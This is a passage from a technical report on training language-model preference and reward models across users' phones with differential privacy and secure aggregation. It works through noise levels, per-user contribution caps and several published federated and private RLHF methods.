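The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. If only 1,000 of ten million directions have noticeable curvature, the noise does roughly as much harm as it would in a model with 1,000 parameters. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model may well be such a case.

Training over many rounds also helps, because a consistent signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the noise grows only in proportion to √T. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.41 in one round therefore becomes 4.1 after 100. Agarwal and colleagues' handwriting model learned with roughly a million parameters and only 100 users per round. Even with a noise multiplier of 1, the signal in each round would have been at most a tenth of the noise.

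Preference data may benefit less. If 60% of people push the model in one direction and 40% push it equally hard in the opposite one, the sum is a fifth as long as it would be if everyone agreed, and the ratio for a million parameters falls from 1.3 to 0.26. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) expect DPO to have a weaker signal relative to the noise than ordinary training, because its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two responses. They say it is unknown whether large models tolerate noise as well in preference training as they do elsewhere.

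### Sparse updates

A language model has a table with a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. LLaMA's table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 131 million parameters. A comparison with 500 different tokens changes fewer than 2% of the rows, so Ana's update to the table is mostly zeros.

The phones have to add noise to all 32,000 rows, including those that nobody changed. Adding noise only to the rows that changed would reveal which words people had used, as with the keyboard models described earlier. For the same reason, the phones can't save bandwidth by leaving out the zeros.

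This noise overwhelms the signal from rare words. At a noise multiplier of 5, the noise in one row has a typical length of 5 × √4,096 = 320 times the contribution limit. Ten phones that used "bipolar" could contribute at most 10 times the limit. Even the updates for a word that all 6,500 phones used would add up to only about 290 times the limit, if each phone's update was spread evenly over 500 rows and all the updates pointed in the same direction.

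The simplest solution is to leave the embeddings unchanged. A scoring head, or adapters in the later layers, can learn from the conversation without a separate row for each word. If the embeddings have to change, the developer could choose a fixed list of common words from public text, which uses no privacy budget. Choosing the list from the users' own conversations would require a separate private count.

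### What the phones have to upload

With secure aggregation, phones can't send only their largest gradient entries, because every phone has to mask the same list of entries. In Kairouz and colleagues' protocol, each phone uploads d × log₂(m) bits, where d is the number of parameters and m is the modulus. That is two bytes per parameter when m is 65,536. A million parameters therefore take 2 MB per round, or about 3.5 MB with the overhead that Bonawitz and colleagues estimated for 1,024 users.

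Phones can still compress their updates if they all use the same public formula. Each phone could multiply its update by a shared random matrix that shortens it from d numbers to k, and the server could approximately reverse this after adding the results. By a rough calculation, this compression adds at most (d/k) × (6,500c)² to the squared error, while the privacy noise adds d × (5c)². The compression limit equals the privacy noise when k is (6,500/5)², or about 1.7 million, regardless of the model's size.

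A phone training all 7 billion parameters could therefore send 17 million numbers, or 34 MB instead of 14 GB, while increasing the squared error by at most a tenth. The noise already hides most of the fine detail in the update. Even with compression, the phone still has to store the model and compute the full update.

### FedBis: 53 annotators

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called FedBis. It trains a binary selector, a language model that reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B", instead of a reward model that scores each response separately. Training the selector takes less memory because the device doesn't have to process the two responses separately at each step. Each comparison appears twice, once in each order, so that the selector can't learn to favour a position.

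The main experiment used 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, made by 53 annotators who each contributed between 1 and 12,985. In each of 500 rounds, the server sampled five annotators, and each simulated device trained rank-8 adapters for 30 steps before sending them back for averaging. The server then generated new pairs of summaries from its own posts, used the trained selector to choose between them, and trained a language model on the results with DPO. This last stage did not use the annotators' own comparisons.

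For 6,553 posts, an automated judge compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of posts for which the judge chose the model's summary. FedDPO is the alternative in which the devices train the language model directly.

| Training method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis, 0.5-billion-parameter selector | 86.7% | 89.6% |
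| FedBis, 2-billion-parameter selector | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBis, 7-billion-parameter selector | 82.6% | 91.9% |

The smallest selector did best for Gemma and nearly as well as the largest for LLaMA, which is encouraging for phones because they have little memory. But the test was lenient, since the judge preferred Gemma's summaries to the human ones two-thirds of the time even before preference training. The annotators also met regularly to agree on what made a good summary, which probably made their updates unusually consistent. On general questions, with 200 artificial clients created from Reddit data, FedBis raised the win rate against GPT-4 only from 2.4% to 4.6% for Gemma and from 4.8% to 5.3% for LLaMA. A variant called FedBiscuit groups users with similar preferences.

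FedBis adds no DP noise. The appendix recommends secure aggregation as "a practical solution" for hiding individual updates, but the training procedure as described does not include it, so the server receives each annotator's adapters separately, including those of the person who made a single comparison.

Adding the missing protections would make the noise much larger than the signal. With five people per round and a noise multiplier of 5, the largest possible signal is 1/√d of the noise, where d is the number of parameters, or a thousandth for a million parameters. Each annotator also takes part about 47 times, so the total ε would be about 8 even with that much noise. The win rates therefore show that averaged updates can teach a model people's preferences, but not how well this would work with privacy protection.

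### Other federated systems

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by running all of RLHF on each client. Each client trains a local copy of the main model with its own reward function, so there is no shared reward model. The server averages the clients' changes to the main model. In one test with ten simulated users of a film site, the prediction of high ratings improved from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. In another, five simulated review sites trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write reviews with a chosen sentiment.

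A program generated all the feedback in these experiments, using recorded film ratings in the first and a sentiment classifier in the second. Fan and colleagues use neither DP noise nor secure aggregation in their algorithm. For privacy, they rely on the raw data staying with the clients, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

Several other systems treat a group of people as one client. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a shared preference predictor with ordinary federated averaging and reports 46% faster convergence than centralised training. In *APPA* (2026), each group scores the language model's responses and sends its rewards to the server. The server uses these separate rewards to adjust the groups' weights, and secure aggregation would hide them. Neither approach protects a person from whoever collects the group's data.

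A single reward model trained on summed gradients may still serve people with different tastes. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found that one shared reward model was a better starting point for personalisation than several, provided each client could train its copy long enough afterwards. Those personal changes could stay on Ana's phone, so they would need no noise.

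The choice of which parameters to share matters because DP adds noise to them. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) keeps the small adapters on each client and averages the large base model, so DP would add noise to the part with the most parameters. Sharing a scoring head and keeping the adapters on each client would work much better with DP.

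### Has anyone combined the pieces?

POPri uses securely aggregated scores for DPO, and these scores measure similarity to text on the device. In November 2026, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar wrote that secure aggregation and similar cryptographic methods "have not been integrated with preference optimization pipelines". POPri is a counterexample to that statement as written, but not if the statement is limited to human judgements.

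No published system appears to combine people's own comparisons, on-device limits and noise, and secure aggregation in one training run. FedBis uses real comparisons but recommends secure aggregation without using it, and FedRLHF uses neither.

Jiang and colleagues also write that combining secure aggregation with preference optimisation would require new protocols. That seems doubtful, because secure aggregation adds lists of integers, regardless of the formula that produced them. A DPO or reward-model update can go through the same steps as a keyboard model's update. It is still unclear how much the model can learn once there is enough noise for differential privacy.

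A developer could also collect feedback on whole reward models. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about AI agents, describes a method where the server sends clients several candidate reward functions. Each client reports how well each candidate's scores correlate with its user's judgements, and the server keeps the candidate with the highest total. With 20 candidates, a phone sends 20 numbers instead of thousands or millions. If 6,500 phones take part, a difference of 0.01 in average correlation between two candidates adds up to 65, about twice the noise in that difference at a noise multiplier of 5. One round with an ε of 1.1 could therefore be enough to choose between good candidates, but the developer would first have to build them without the users' comparisons.

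## Limiting users who give most of the feedback

In the FedBis experiment, one annotator made a single comparison and another made 12,985, or 14% of the total. A privacy guarantee for everything a user contributed has to cover both of them. If every device added enough noise to hide 12,985 comparisons, the noise would obscure the other annotators' feedback. With a limit of 100 comparisons per annotator, the devices would add far less noise but discard 99% of the busiest annotator's comparisons.

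### Three heavy tails

Preference data often have heavy tails, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. Comparisons per user, topic popularity and gradient length can all have heavy tails.

The number of comparisons per user affects the noise because the sensitivity has to cover the most that one person can add. How popular a topic is doesn't change the noise. If 5,000 people judge one pair of answers and two people judge another, each person still changes a total by 1, so both totals contain the same amount of noise. That noise obscures the result for the less popular pair more, but limiting individual users wouldn't help.

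Feedback is often spread unevenly across both users and the items they rate. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) reports that on Debate.org, where visitors vote on debates, most users voted in few debates and most debates had very few voters, while a few debates had hundreds. Chatbot prompts also include many rare topics. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sorted people's opening prompts by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, and the other 30% didn't fit any of them.

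Gradient length matters when phones train the reward model. In the weighted-sum model, the gradient of one comparison is (p − y)x, so it is long if the two answers have very different features and the model didn't expect the user's choice. Zhang and colleagues assume that the features have a fixed maximum length, which also limits the gradient's length. A developer can make this assumption true by rescaling the features. If the phones train deeper layers, however, only clipping limits the length of the gradients.

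### How concentrated real feedback is

A few people can produce most of the data in paid annotation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset. When the researchers reviewed their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the paper's roughly 162,000 comparisons, those 20 people made about 6,500 each on average.

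Volunteer projects can have the same problem. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with 461,292 quality ratings, collected with the help of more than 13,500 volunteers, or about 34 ratings per person. The paper reports that a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. The project awarded points and published leaderboards, which probably encouraged this.

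Votes seem to be less concentrated on websites where anyone can vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, or fewer than three each, but this average doesn't show whether a few users voted far more than the rest. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a similar site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, where 8,096 users cast a median of 8 votes and a mean of 15.2, and 3.7% of them cast more than 50. Ebert sees this as broad participation rather than domination by "super voters". Still, the roughly 300 people who cast more than 50 votes must account for at least 12% of the total, and without a cap on votes per user, there would have to be enough noise to hide the contribution of the most active one.

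A developer who recruits participants can prevent a few of them from giving most of the feedback by setting a quota for each person. Kirk and colleagues asked each of their 1,500 participants for six conversations and received 8,011, an average of 5.3 per person. A quota is harder to impose on people who click on feedback buttons whenever they like. None of these datasets shows how unevenly that feedback is distributed among users of a commercial chatbot.

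### When the privacy guarantee fails

If each device enforces the limit, the privacy guarantee holds even when a few users give most of the feedback. With a limit of 10 comparisons, someone with 500 can change the total no more than someone with 10. The uneven participation still reduces accuracy, because a low limit discards data and a high limit requires more noise. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes this trade-off as a continuing problem in practice, despite theoretical work on it.

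The privacy guarantee can break if the limit isn't enforced, as in the earlier example of faulty phone software, or if each device enforces it separately, since a person with a phone and a laptop can then exceed it. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* points out that to enforce a limit, a central collector has to keep user identifiers that it could otherwise delete. Phones can count their own contributions without sending an identifier, but enforcing one limit across several devices requires some way to link them.

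Another mistake is to choose the cap by looking at the private data. If a developer sets the cap to the largest number of comparisons anyone made and publishes it, a cap of 12,985 reveals that someone made exactly that many. Removing that person would also change the noise in every total. The developer can avoid this by fixing the cap in advance, perhaps using public data, or by choosing it with DP.

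*Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, takes the second approach. Each day, its system counts contributions per person and uses the exponential mechanism to choose a cap near a desired quantile. This mechanism gives each candidate cap a score u and selects it with probability proportional to

e^(εu / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one person can change the score. Better candidates are more likely to win, but no single person has much influence on the choice. The paper calculates a zCDP cost for this step, which counts towards the total privacy loss.

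The last mistake is to limit how much a person contributes to each round but not how many rounds they join, because privacy losses add up across rounds.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the label of a single comparison during DPO, so its guarantee also weakens for anyone who makes many comparisons. The privacy loss grows with each pass over the data too. The method randomises the gradient along only one direction, which is enough because the gradients for the two possible labels differ only along that direction. It worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

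### A worked example of choosing a cap

Suppose 10,000 people vote on 1,000 pairs of answers. Nine thousand of them cast one vote each, 900 cast 10 and 100 cast 500, so 1% of the users cast 74% of the 68,000 votes. Each person votes at most once on any pair, the votes are spread evenly across the pairs, and 60% of people prefer B. The phones use signed counters and discrete Laplace noise at ε = 1, and anyone above the cap submits a random selection of their votes.

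| Cap | Votes kept | Expected margin per pair | Sampling error | Noise | Margin ÷ total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 68,000 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 707 | 0.02 |

(The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.)

Keeping all the votes gives by far the worst result. Raising the cap from 1 to 500 multiplies the margin by 6.8 but the noise by about 500. With Laplace noise, a higher cap never improves the margin relative to the noise, because doubling the cap at most doubles the number of votes. A higher cap can only reduce the relative sampling error, which helps when each pair already has many voters. If the same people voted on only 100 pairs, a cap of 3 would be slightly better than a cap of 1, with a ratio of 2.08 instead of 2.02.

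A cap can also change the result when the busiest users have different preferences from everyone else. Suppose the 100 busiest users choose B 90% of the time and everyone else is evenly split. A cap of 1 then reduces B's share of the votes from 79% to 50.4%. The capped result is a biased estimate of the average over all comparisons, but it is much closer than the uncapped result to the average over people.

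In *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*, Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2022) give a simple rule for choosing the cap. With d totals and Laplace noise, the cap should be the k-th largest number of contributions from any one person, where k is d/ε rounded up. Raising the cap by one keeps one more vote from each person above it, but adds about 1/ε to the expected noise in each total, or d/ε overall, so raising it is worthwhile while more than d/ε people are above it. Liu and colleagues prove that the rule's expected error is at most twice that of the best possible cap.

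In the example, d/ε is 1,000 and the 1,000th largest contribution is 10, so the rule gives a cap of 10. But a cap of 1 has more than twice the margin-to-error ratio. The results differ because Liu and colleagues count every discarded vote as an error, and by that measure caps of 1 and 10 both have a total error of about 59,000 votes. Training a reward model mainly requires knowing which answer people prefer and by how much, so the lower cap suits it better.

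Under this rule, the best cap also depends on how many totals the developer wants. If the developer only wanted to know how often people choose the shorter answer, d would be 1 and the cap would be 500, so nobody would lose any votes. The noise of 707 would be about 1% of the 68,000 votes.

### Gaussian noise when people vote often

Gaussian noise suits users with many votes better than Laplace noise does, because the amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the Euclidean length of a user's vector. For k signed votes on k different pairs, that length is √k, while Laplace noise depends on the sum of absolute values, which is k. For someone with 500 votes, the length is about 22.4 and the sum is 500. The phone has to prevent repeated votes on the same pair, because 500 identical votes on one pair would give the vector a length of 500.

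By the zCDP formula in the previous section, ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶ requires a noise multiplier of about 5.35.

| Cap | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise | Margin ÷ total error with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 707 | 120 | 0.11 |

Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise for caps above about 14, and at a cap of 500 it makes the result almost six times as accurate. A cap of 1 with Laplace noise is still the best choice because so few people have more than one vote.

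A high cap is worthwhile when most users reach it, especially with Gaussian noise. If each of the 10,000 users instead casts 50 votes, a cap of 50 gives a ratio of 1.35 with Laplace noise and 2.29 with Gaussian noise, compared with 0.59 for a cap of 1 with Laplace noise.

### Giving each comparison less weight

A phone can reduce the weight of votes instead of discarding them. In the weighted normalisation that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use for locations, each person has a total weight of 1, so someone with 500 votes adds or subtracts 1/500 for each pair. In the example, this raises the ratio only from 0.59 to 0.61, before any loss from rounding, because sampling error falls slightly while the noise stays about the same. The busiest 1% of users still have only 1% of the total weight.

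With Gaussian noise, the phone can scale each person's vector to a Euclidean length of 1. If someone casts k votes, each vote then has a weight of 1/√k, for a total weight of √k. This raises the ratio from 0.32 to 0.46, but it gives a person with 500 votes about 22 times the total weight of someone with one.

For a reward model, the equivalent of weighted normalisation is to average the gradients of a user's comparisons before clipping. The average contains information from every comparison, but it is no longer than the longest individual gradient and may be much shorter. If 500 gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.045. With a clipping limit of 1, the phones must still add enough noise to protect an update of length 1, so the noise can be reduced only by lowering the limit.

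Adaptive clipping finds a suitable limit during training. Each phone adds one entry to its vector, which is 1 if its update was longer than the current limit and 0 if not. The server receives the noisy total of these entries and adjusts the limit each round until a chosen proportion of phones, such as 10%, have updates longer than the limit. This uses little of the privacy budget, because even at ε = 0.1 the noise in the extra total is about 14 phones, which is negligible if 10,000 take part. The developer still has to include the ε used by every adjustment in the total.

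The difficulty is choosing the right proportion. Liu and colleagues compared several caps for counting words in Twitter posts at ε = 1. Their own method used an additional ε of 0.1 to find a cap that minimised an estimate of the error. For 1,000 words, the total error as a share of all the counts was:

| Cap | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' private choice | 14.8% |
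| 90th percentile of contributions | 27.0% |
| Median contribution | 59.1% |

Capping at the 90th percentile nearly doubled the error, even though the developer could see the exact percentile without using any privacy budget. Choosing the cap that minimises the estimated error is therefore safer than using a standard percentile. These tests used a trusted collector. With secure aggregation, each phone could report the error it would have under each cap on a short list, and the server would receive only the noisy totals.

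### Randomising every label

Zhang and colleagues apply label DP to all of a user's comparisons together. In their analysis, n users each make m comparisons, and the score is a weighted sum of d features.

They first consider randomised response, the coin-flipping method described at the start of the report. To give a user with m labels a total guarantee of ε, the phone has to protect each label with ε/m. It therefore reports the true label with probability

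e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m)).

Training directly on the randomised labels would pull the predicted probabilities towards 50%, so Zhang and colleagues correct the loss function to remove this bias. The correction doesn't restore the information lost through randomisation. The last column of the next table is calculated from the part of their error formula that depends on m, for a fixed number of users and ε = 1.

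| Labels per user | Chance of reporting the true label | Error relative to one label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 50.25% | 9.2 |

More data make the model worse. For large m, each label carries a signal proportional to ε/m, and averaging nm labels reduces the random error only by a factor of √(nm). The estimation error in the weights is therefore of the order of

d√m / (ε√n).

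A phone that picked one label at random and protected it with the full ε would do better than one that reported all its labels, just as a cap of 1 worked best in the voting example.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm with this user-level guarantee. Apart from constant factors, the error in the worst case is at least

d / √(nm) + √d / (√m × n × ε).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. Both shrink as m increases, so users' additional comparisons should help reduce the total error. The error added by privacy also shrinks as 1/n, while the error of randomised response shrinks only as 1/√n.

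### AUP-RLHF

To get closer to this bound, Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm called AUP-RLHF, which relies on averages varying less than individual comparisons. If all users make many comparisons and share the same underlying preferences, their average gradients should be close together. Replacing one user's average then changes the overall average only slightly, so hiding the change takes less noise.

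Each training step works as follows:

1. The server picks a random batch of users and averages the gradients of each user's comparisons.
2. It measures the distance between every two users' averages. A noisy test checks whether about 80% of the pairs are within a distance τ, and the algorithm stops if they aren't.
3. The server removes outliers. It drops a user if fewer than half of the batch are within 2τ of that user's average, and keeps the user if at least two-thirds are. In between, it decides at random, with a probability that rises with the number of close neighbours.
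4. It averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and updates the reward model.

With m comparisons per user, τ can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, whereas an ordinary clipping limit stays fixed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error due to privacy is at most of the order of d√d / (√m × n × ε), which is still d times the corresponding term in the lower bound. The proof also requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, and the loss functions of large neural networks generally don't have one.

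Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on generating positive film reviews, with 2,500 users and 10 comparisons each, and on summarising Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each. They trained only the last layer of a small reward model, then used its scores to train Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. They compared AUP-RLHF with randomised response, with a method that scales up a guarantee for single comparisons, and with user-wise DP-SGD, which averages each user's gradients and clips the result to a fixed limit.

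AUP-RLHF did best on both tasks. On film reviews, it earned higher rewards than the other private methods for the same amount of change to the language model. On summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with what the model wrote before preference training. Gemma trained with AUP-RLHF won 63% of the comparisons at ε = 8. At ε = 3, it won 39% and every private method won less than half, so private preference training made the summaries worse.

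The advantage in noise also depends on ε and m. Zhang and colleagues report these noise levels for the summaries:

| ε | AUP-RLHF, m = 5 | DP-SGD, m = 5 | AUP-RLHF, m = 50 | DP-SGD, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

At ε = 1 and 50 comparisons per user, the advantage disappears. These tests fix the total number of comparisons, so a larger m (more comparisons per user) means fewer users in each batch and more noise.

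AUP-RLHF is also incompatible with secure aggregation as it stands, because the server has to compare individual users' gradients to find the outliers, and secure aggregation hides those gradients. User-wise DP-SGD works with secure aggregation, because each phone can average and clip its own gradients before masking them.

### What changes when users contribute different amounts

Zhang and colleagues give every user the same number of comparisons, m, in both their analysis and their experiments. Their 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each make 90,000 in total, close to the 92,858 Reddit summary comparisons in the FedBis experiment, which came from only 53 annotators. If the data are the same, the 1,800 users are artificial groups of equal size, and this grouping removed the heavy tail in how many comparisons each real annotator made.

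Randomised response remains private if each phone uses its own m, but each user provides less information as m rises. Using the largest m for everyone would be worse, because with a maximum of 500, even someone with one comparison would report the true label only 50.05% of the time.

AUP-RLHF loses more in the worked example, where 90% of users have a single comparison. These users have nothing to average, so their gradients vary as much as individual comparisons do. If τ were small enough to suit the users with 500 comparisons, most pairs of users' gradients would probably be too far apart and the algorithm would stop. If τ were large enough for the single comparisons, the noise would be about the same as with an ordinary clipping limit. Differences in taste cause a similar problem, because more comparisons bring each user's average closer to that user's own preferences, which may be far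 from everyone else's.

Other researchers have developed methods for unequal contributions, though mostly for estimating averages rather than training reward models. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, derive the best way to limit contributions within a broad class of methods, based on the worst possible dataset. For a single yes-or-no question, with answers recorded as 0 or 1, their threshold T is the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest number of answers from one person. Users with at most T answers submit them unchanged. If someone has m answers and m is larger than T, each answer becomes

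1/2 − T/(2m) for "no" and 1/2 + T/(2m) for "yes".

With T = 10 and m = 500, these values are 0.49 and 0.51. For signed votes, the method is equivalent to weighting each vote by T/m, so nobody's total weight exceeds T. A phone could do this easily, since it has its own m and needs only T from the server.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Mean Estimation under User-level Differential Privacy* (2024) estimates the average by minimising a loss that grows with the square of small deviations but only in proportion to large ones, so extreme values have less influence. This replaces clipping, which can cause severe bias when the data have heavy tails. The loss can treat users differently depending on how much data they have, and the paper reports that unequal contributions affect this method much less than the usual clipping method. With secure aggregation, phones would probably have to search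 for the minimum over several rounds, each with its own noise.

These methods also have to specify whether the number of comparisons each user makes is private. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) distinguishes a guarantee that protects this number from one that treats it as public. Rameshwar and Tandon assume the numbers are known, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the labels. But if Ana usually gives no feedback and then rates 200 answers in the week after her diagnosis, the number may be revealing even if nobody can see what she rated. A capped vote total protects the number if there is enough noise to hide whether all of her feedback was included or none of it was.

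## How much accuracy private preference training loses

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether noise goes into every report, as in local DP, or only into the total, as in central and distributed DP. The difference appears even with a single pair of answers, and the same pattern appears in proofs about whole reward models.

### One pair with 100 votes

Suppose 100 people, drawn from a population in which 60% prefer answer B, vote on one pair of answers. The expected margin for B is 20 votes. The privacy guarantee must cover how each person voted, at ε = 1, so the datasets D and D′ differ in one flipped label.

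With randomised response, each phone reports the true label with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite label otherwise. This shrinks the average margin to 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 of its true size, so the server divides the reported margin by 0.462. The division corrects the average but also raises the margin's standard deviation from 9.96 votes to 21.5.

With distributed DP, the phones add their votes to one signed counter through secure aggregation. Flipping a label changes the counter by 2, so the discrete Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 votes. The sampling error is 9.8 votes, so the combined error is √(9.8² + 2.8²) = 10.2 votes.

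| Method | Error added by privacy | Total error | Equivalent number of votes without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Distributed DP | 2.8 | 10.2 | 92 |
| Randomised response | 19.2 | 21.5 | 21 |

With randomised response, the total would favour the wrong answer about 18% of the time, compared with less than 3% with distributed DP. Randomised response would need about 450 voters to estimate the split as accurately as distributed DP does with 100.

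This advantage depends on having enough votes in the same shard. The error from randomised response grows with the square root of the number of votes, while the noise in the counter stays at 2.8.

| Votes on the pair in one shard | Error from randomised response | Noise with distributed DP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 2.8 |

Randomised response is slightly more accurate than distributed DP when a pair has only one or two votes. Most pairs from people's own prompts have only one voter, so distributed DP offers little benefit for these comparisons if the server counts votes pair by pair.

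Randomised response also reveals which pair each person judged, whereas a list of signed counters with noise added can hide it. Moving a vote from one pair to another changes two totals by 1 each, so the same noise hides the choice of pair at ε = 1 as well. Local DP could hide it only if every phone randomised an entry for every pair. If 10,000 phones each added their own discrete Laplace noise to every entry, each total would have noise of about 280 votes.

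### The same gap in a whole reward model

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that local and central label DP differ in a similar way when the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons together. Their model scores responses with a weighted sum of features, and they measure the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. Without privacy, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Leaving out the number of features, label privacy adds an error of the order of

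- 1 / ((e^ε − 1)√n) under local DP,
- 1 / (εn) under central DP.

With 100 times as many comparisons, the error added by local DP falls by a factor of 10 and the error added by central DP falls by a factor of 100. Ordinary sampling error also falls by a factor of 10, so local DP multiplies it by a constant however much data the developer collects, while central DP's share of the total error shrinks towards zero.

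The local method relies on a corrected loss function. Let α = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) be the chance that a phone reports the true label, and let ỹ be the label it reports. The corrected gradient for one comparison is

((2α − 1)p + (1 − α) − ỹ)x.

The gradient computed from the phone's report, averaged over the phone's random choice, is (2α − 1)(p − y)x, which is the true gradient multiplied by a constant. In Ana's comparison from earlier, the model gives her choice of B a probability of 0.27. At ε = 1, the number multiplying x is −0.61 if her phone reports B and 0.39 if it reports A. The average is −0.34, which is 0.46 times the true value of −0.73. The training steps are shorter and noisier, but on average they point in the right direction.

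A more obvious method keeps ordinary maximum likelihood and includes the chance of a flip in the predicted probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues could bound that method's error only when ε is more than twice the largest possible score. If scores can reach 3, ε must exceed 6, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

The bounds for central and local DP assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the features and weights have limited length, and that the compared answers differ in every direction of the feature space. They also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible score, from about 10 when that score is 1 to about 400 when it is 3. The bounds are therefore useful for predicting how the error changes with n and ε, but not the error of a particular system. In simulations with 3 to 10 features and up to 10,000 artificial comparisons, the non-private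 estimate was the most accurate, followed by central and then local DP, as expected.

Distributed DP can match the central noise level, but phones can't run the central algorithm directly. That algorithm adds one random term to the loss over the pooled data and then finds the exact minimum. Phones would have to approach the minimum through many rounds of summed gradients, with noise in every round. Collecting vote totals avoids these repeated rounds, because the server can do all the fitting afterwards.

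### When label privacy is almost free

In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) analyse a method that needs only such totals. For each pair of responses, their algorithm calculates the share of votes for one of them and adds Gaussian noise. It then combines the noisy shares to estimate which response to each prompt is best. The algorithm guarantees central DP for one label.

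The noise in a vote share has a standard deviation of

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (ε × number of votes on the pair).

For ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise added to the vote total has a standard deviation of about 5.3 votes, however many people voted. With 100 votes and a 60/40 split, the noise is 5.3 percentage points and the sampling error is 4.9. With 10,000 votes and the same split, the noise falls to 0.05 points and the sampling error to 0.49.

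Chen and Tan measure the average reward lost when the algorithm picks the wrong response. Without privacy, their bound on this loss falls exponentially with the dataset size n, as e^(−n/(CH)), where C is a constant and H measures how hard the best response is to identify. H is large when the best response is only slightly better than another one. With label privacy, the exponent is proportional to the smaller of n/H and (n/K)², where K depends on ε, δ and the data. The squared term grows faster, so once n exceeds K²/H, label privacy no longer affects the order of the exponent.

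The result applies only when the set of prompts and responses is fixed and finite, and each compared pair keeps the same share of the comparisons as the dataset grows, so that every pair keeps getting more votes. Scores must also be linear and bounded, each prompt must have a single best response, and the compared pairs must contain enough information to rank the responses in pairs nobody compared. A developer's shared ballot could meet the conditions on the data, but feedback on people's own questions would not, because more users would mostly bring new prompts rather than more votes on the old ones.

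### Training a language model on randomised labels

In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), Wu, Thareja and colleagues tested local label DP on 38,821 real comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, flipping labels at random. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used its scores to train the language model with PPO.

They also showed that, in their error bound, n randomised labels count for only as much as

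n × ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))²

true ones. The third column of the table applies this formula to their training set.

| ε per label | Chance of keeping the true label | Equivalent number of true labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2,330 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 22,500 | 0.607 |

The model had a win rate of 0.538 before preference training, and a model trained with non-private DPO reached 0.704. The test set had 2,313 comparisons, so each win rate has a standard error of about 0.01. The win rates at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore hard to distinguish from the win rate before preference training, but the improvement at ε = 2 is clear.

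The two models were trained with different algorithms, so the gap between 0.607 and 0.704 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. Wu and colleagues did not report results for their own method without randomised labels. At ε = 2, the randomised labels were still equivalent to more than half of the original dataset, so the change of algorithm may account for much of the difference.

They also analysed an online version, in which the developer keeps collecting comparisons as the model improves. At ε = 1, privacy makes the bound on the total reward lost during training about 4.7 times as large. They did not test this version, because its method for choosing new responses takes too much computation.

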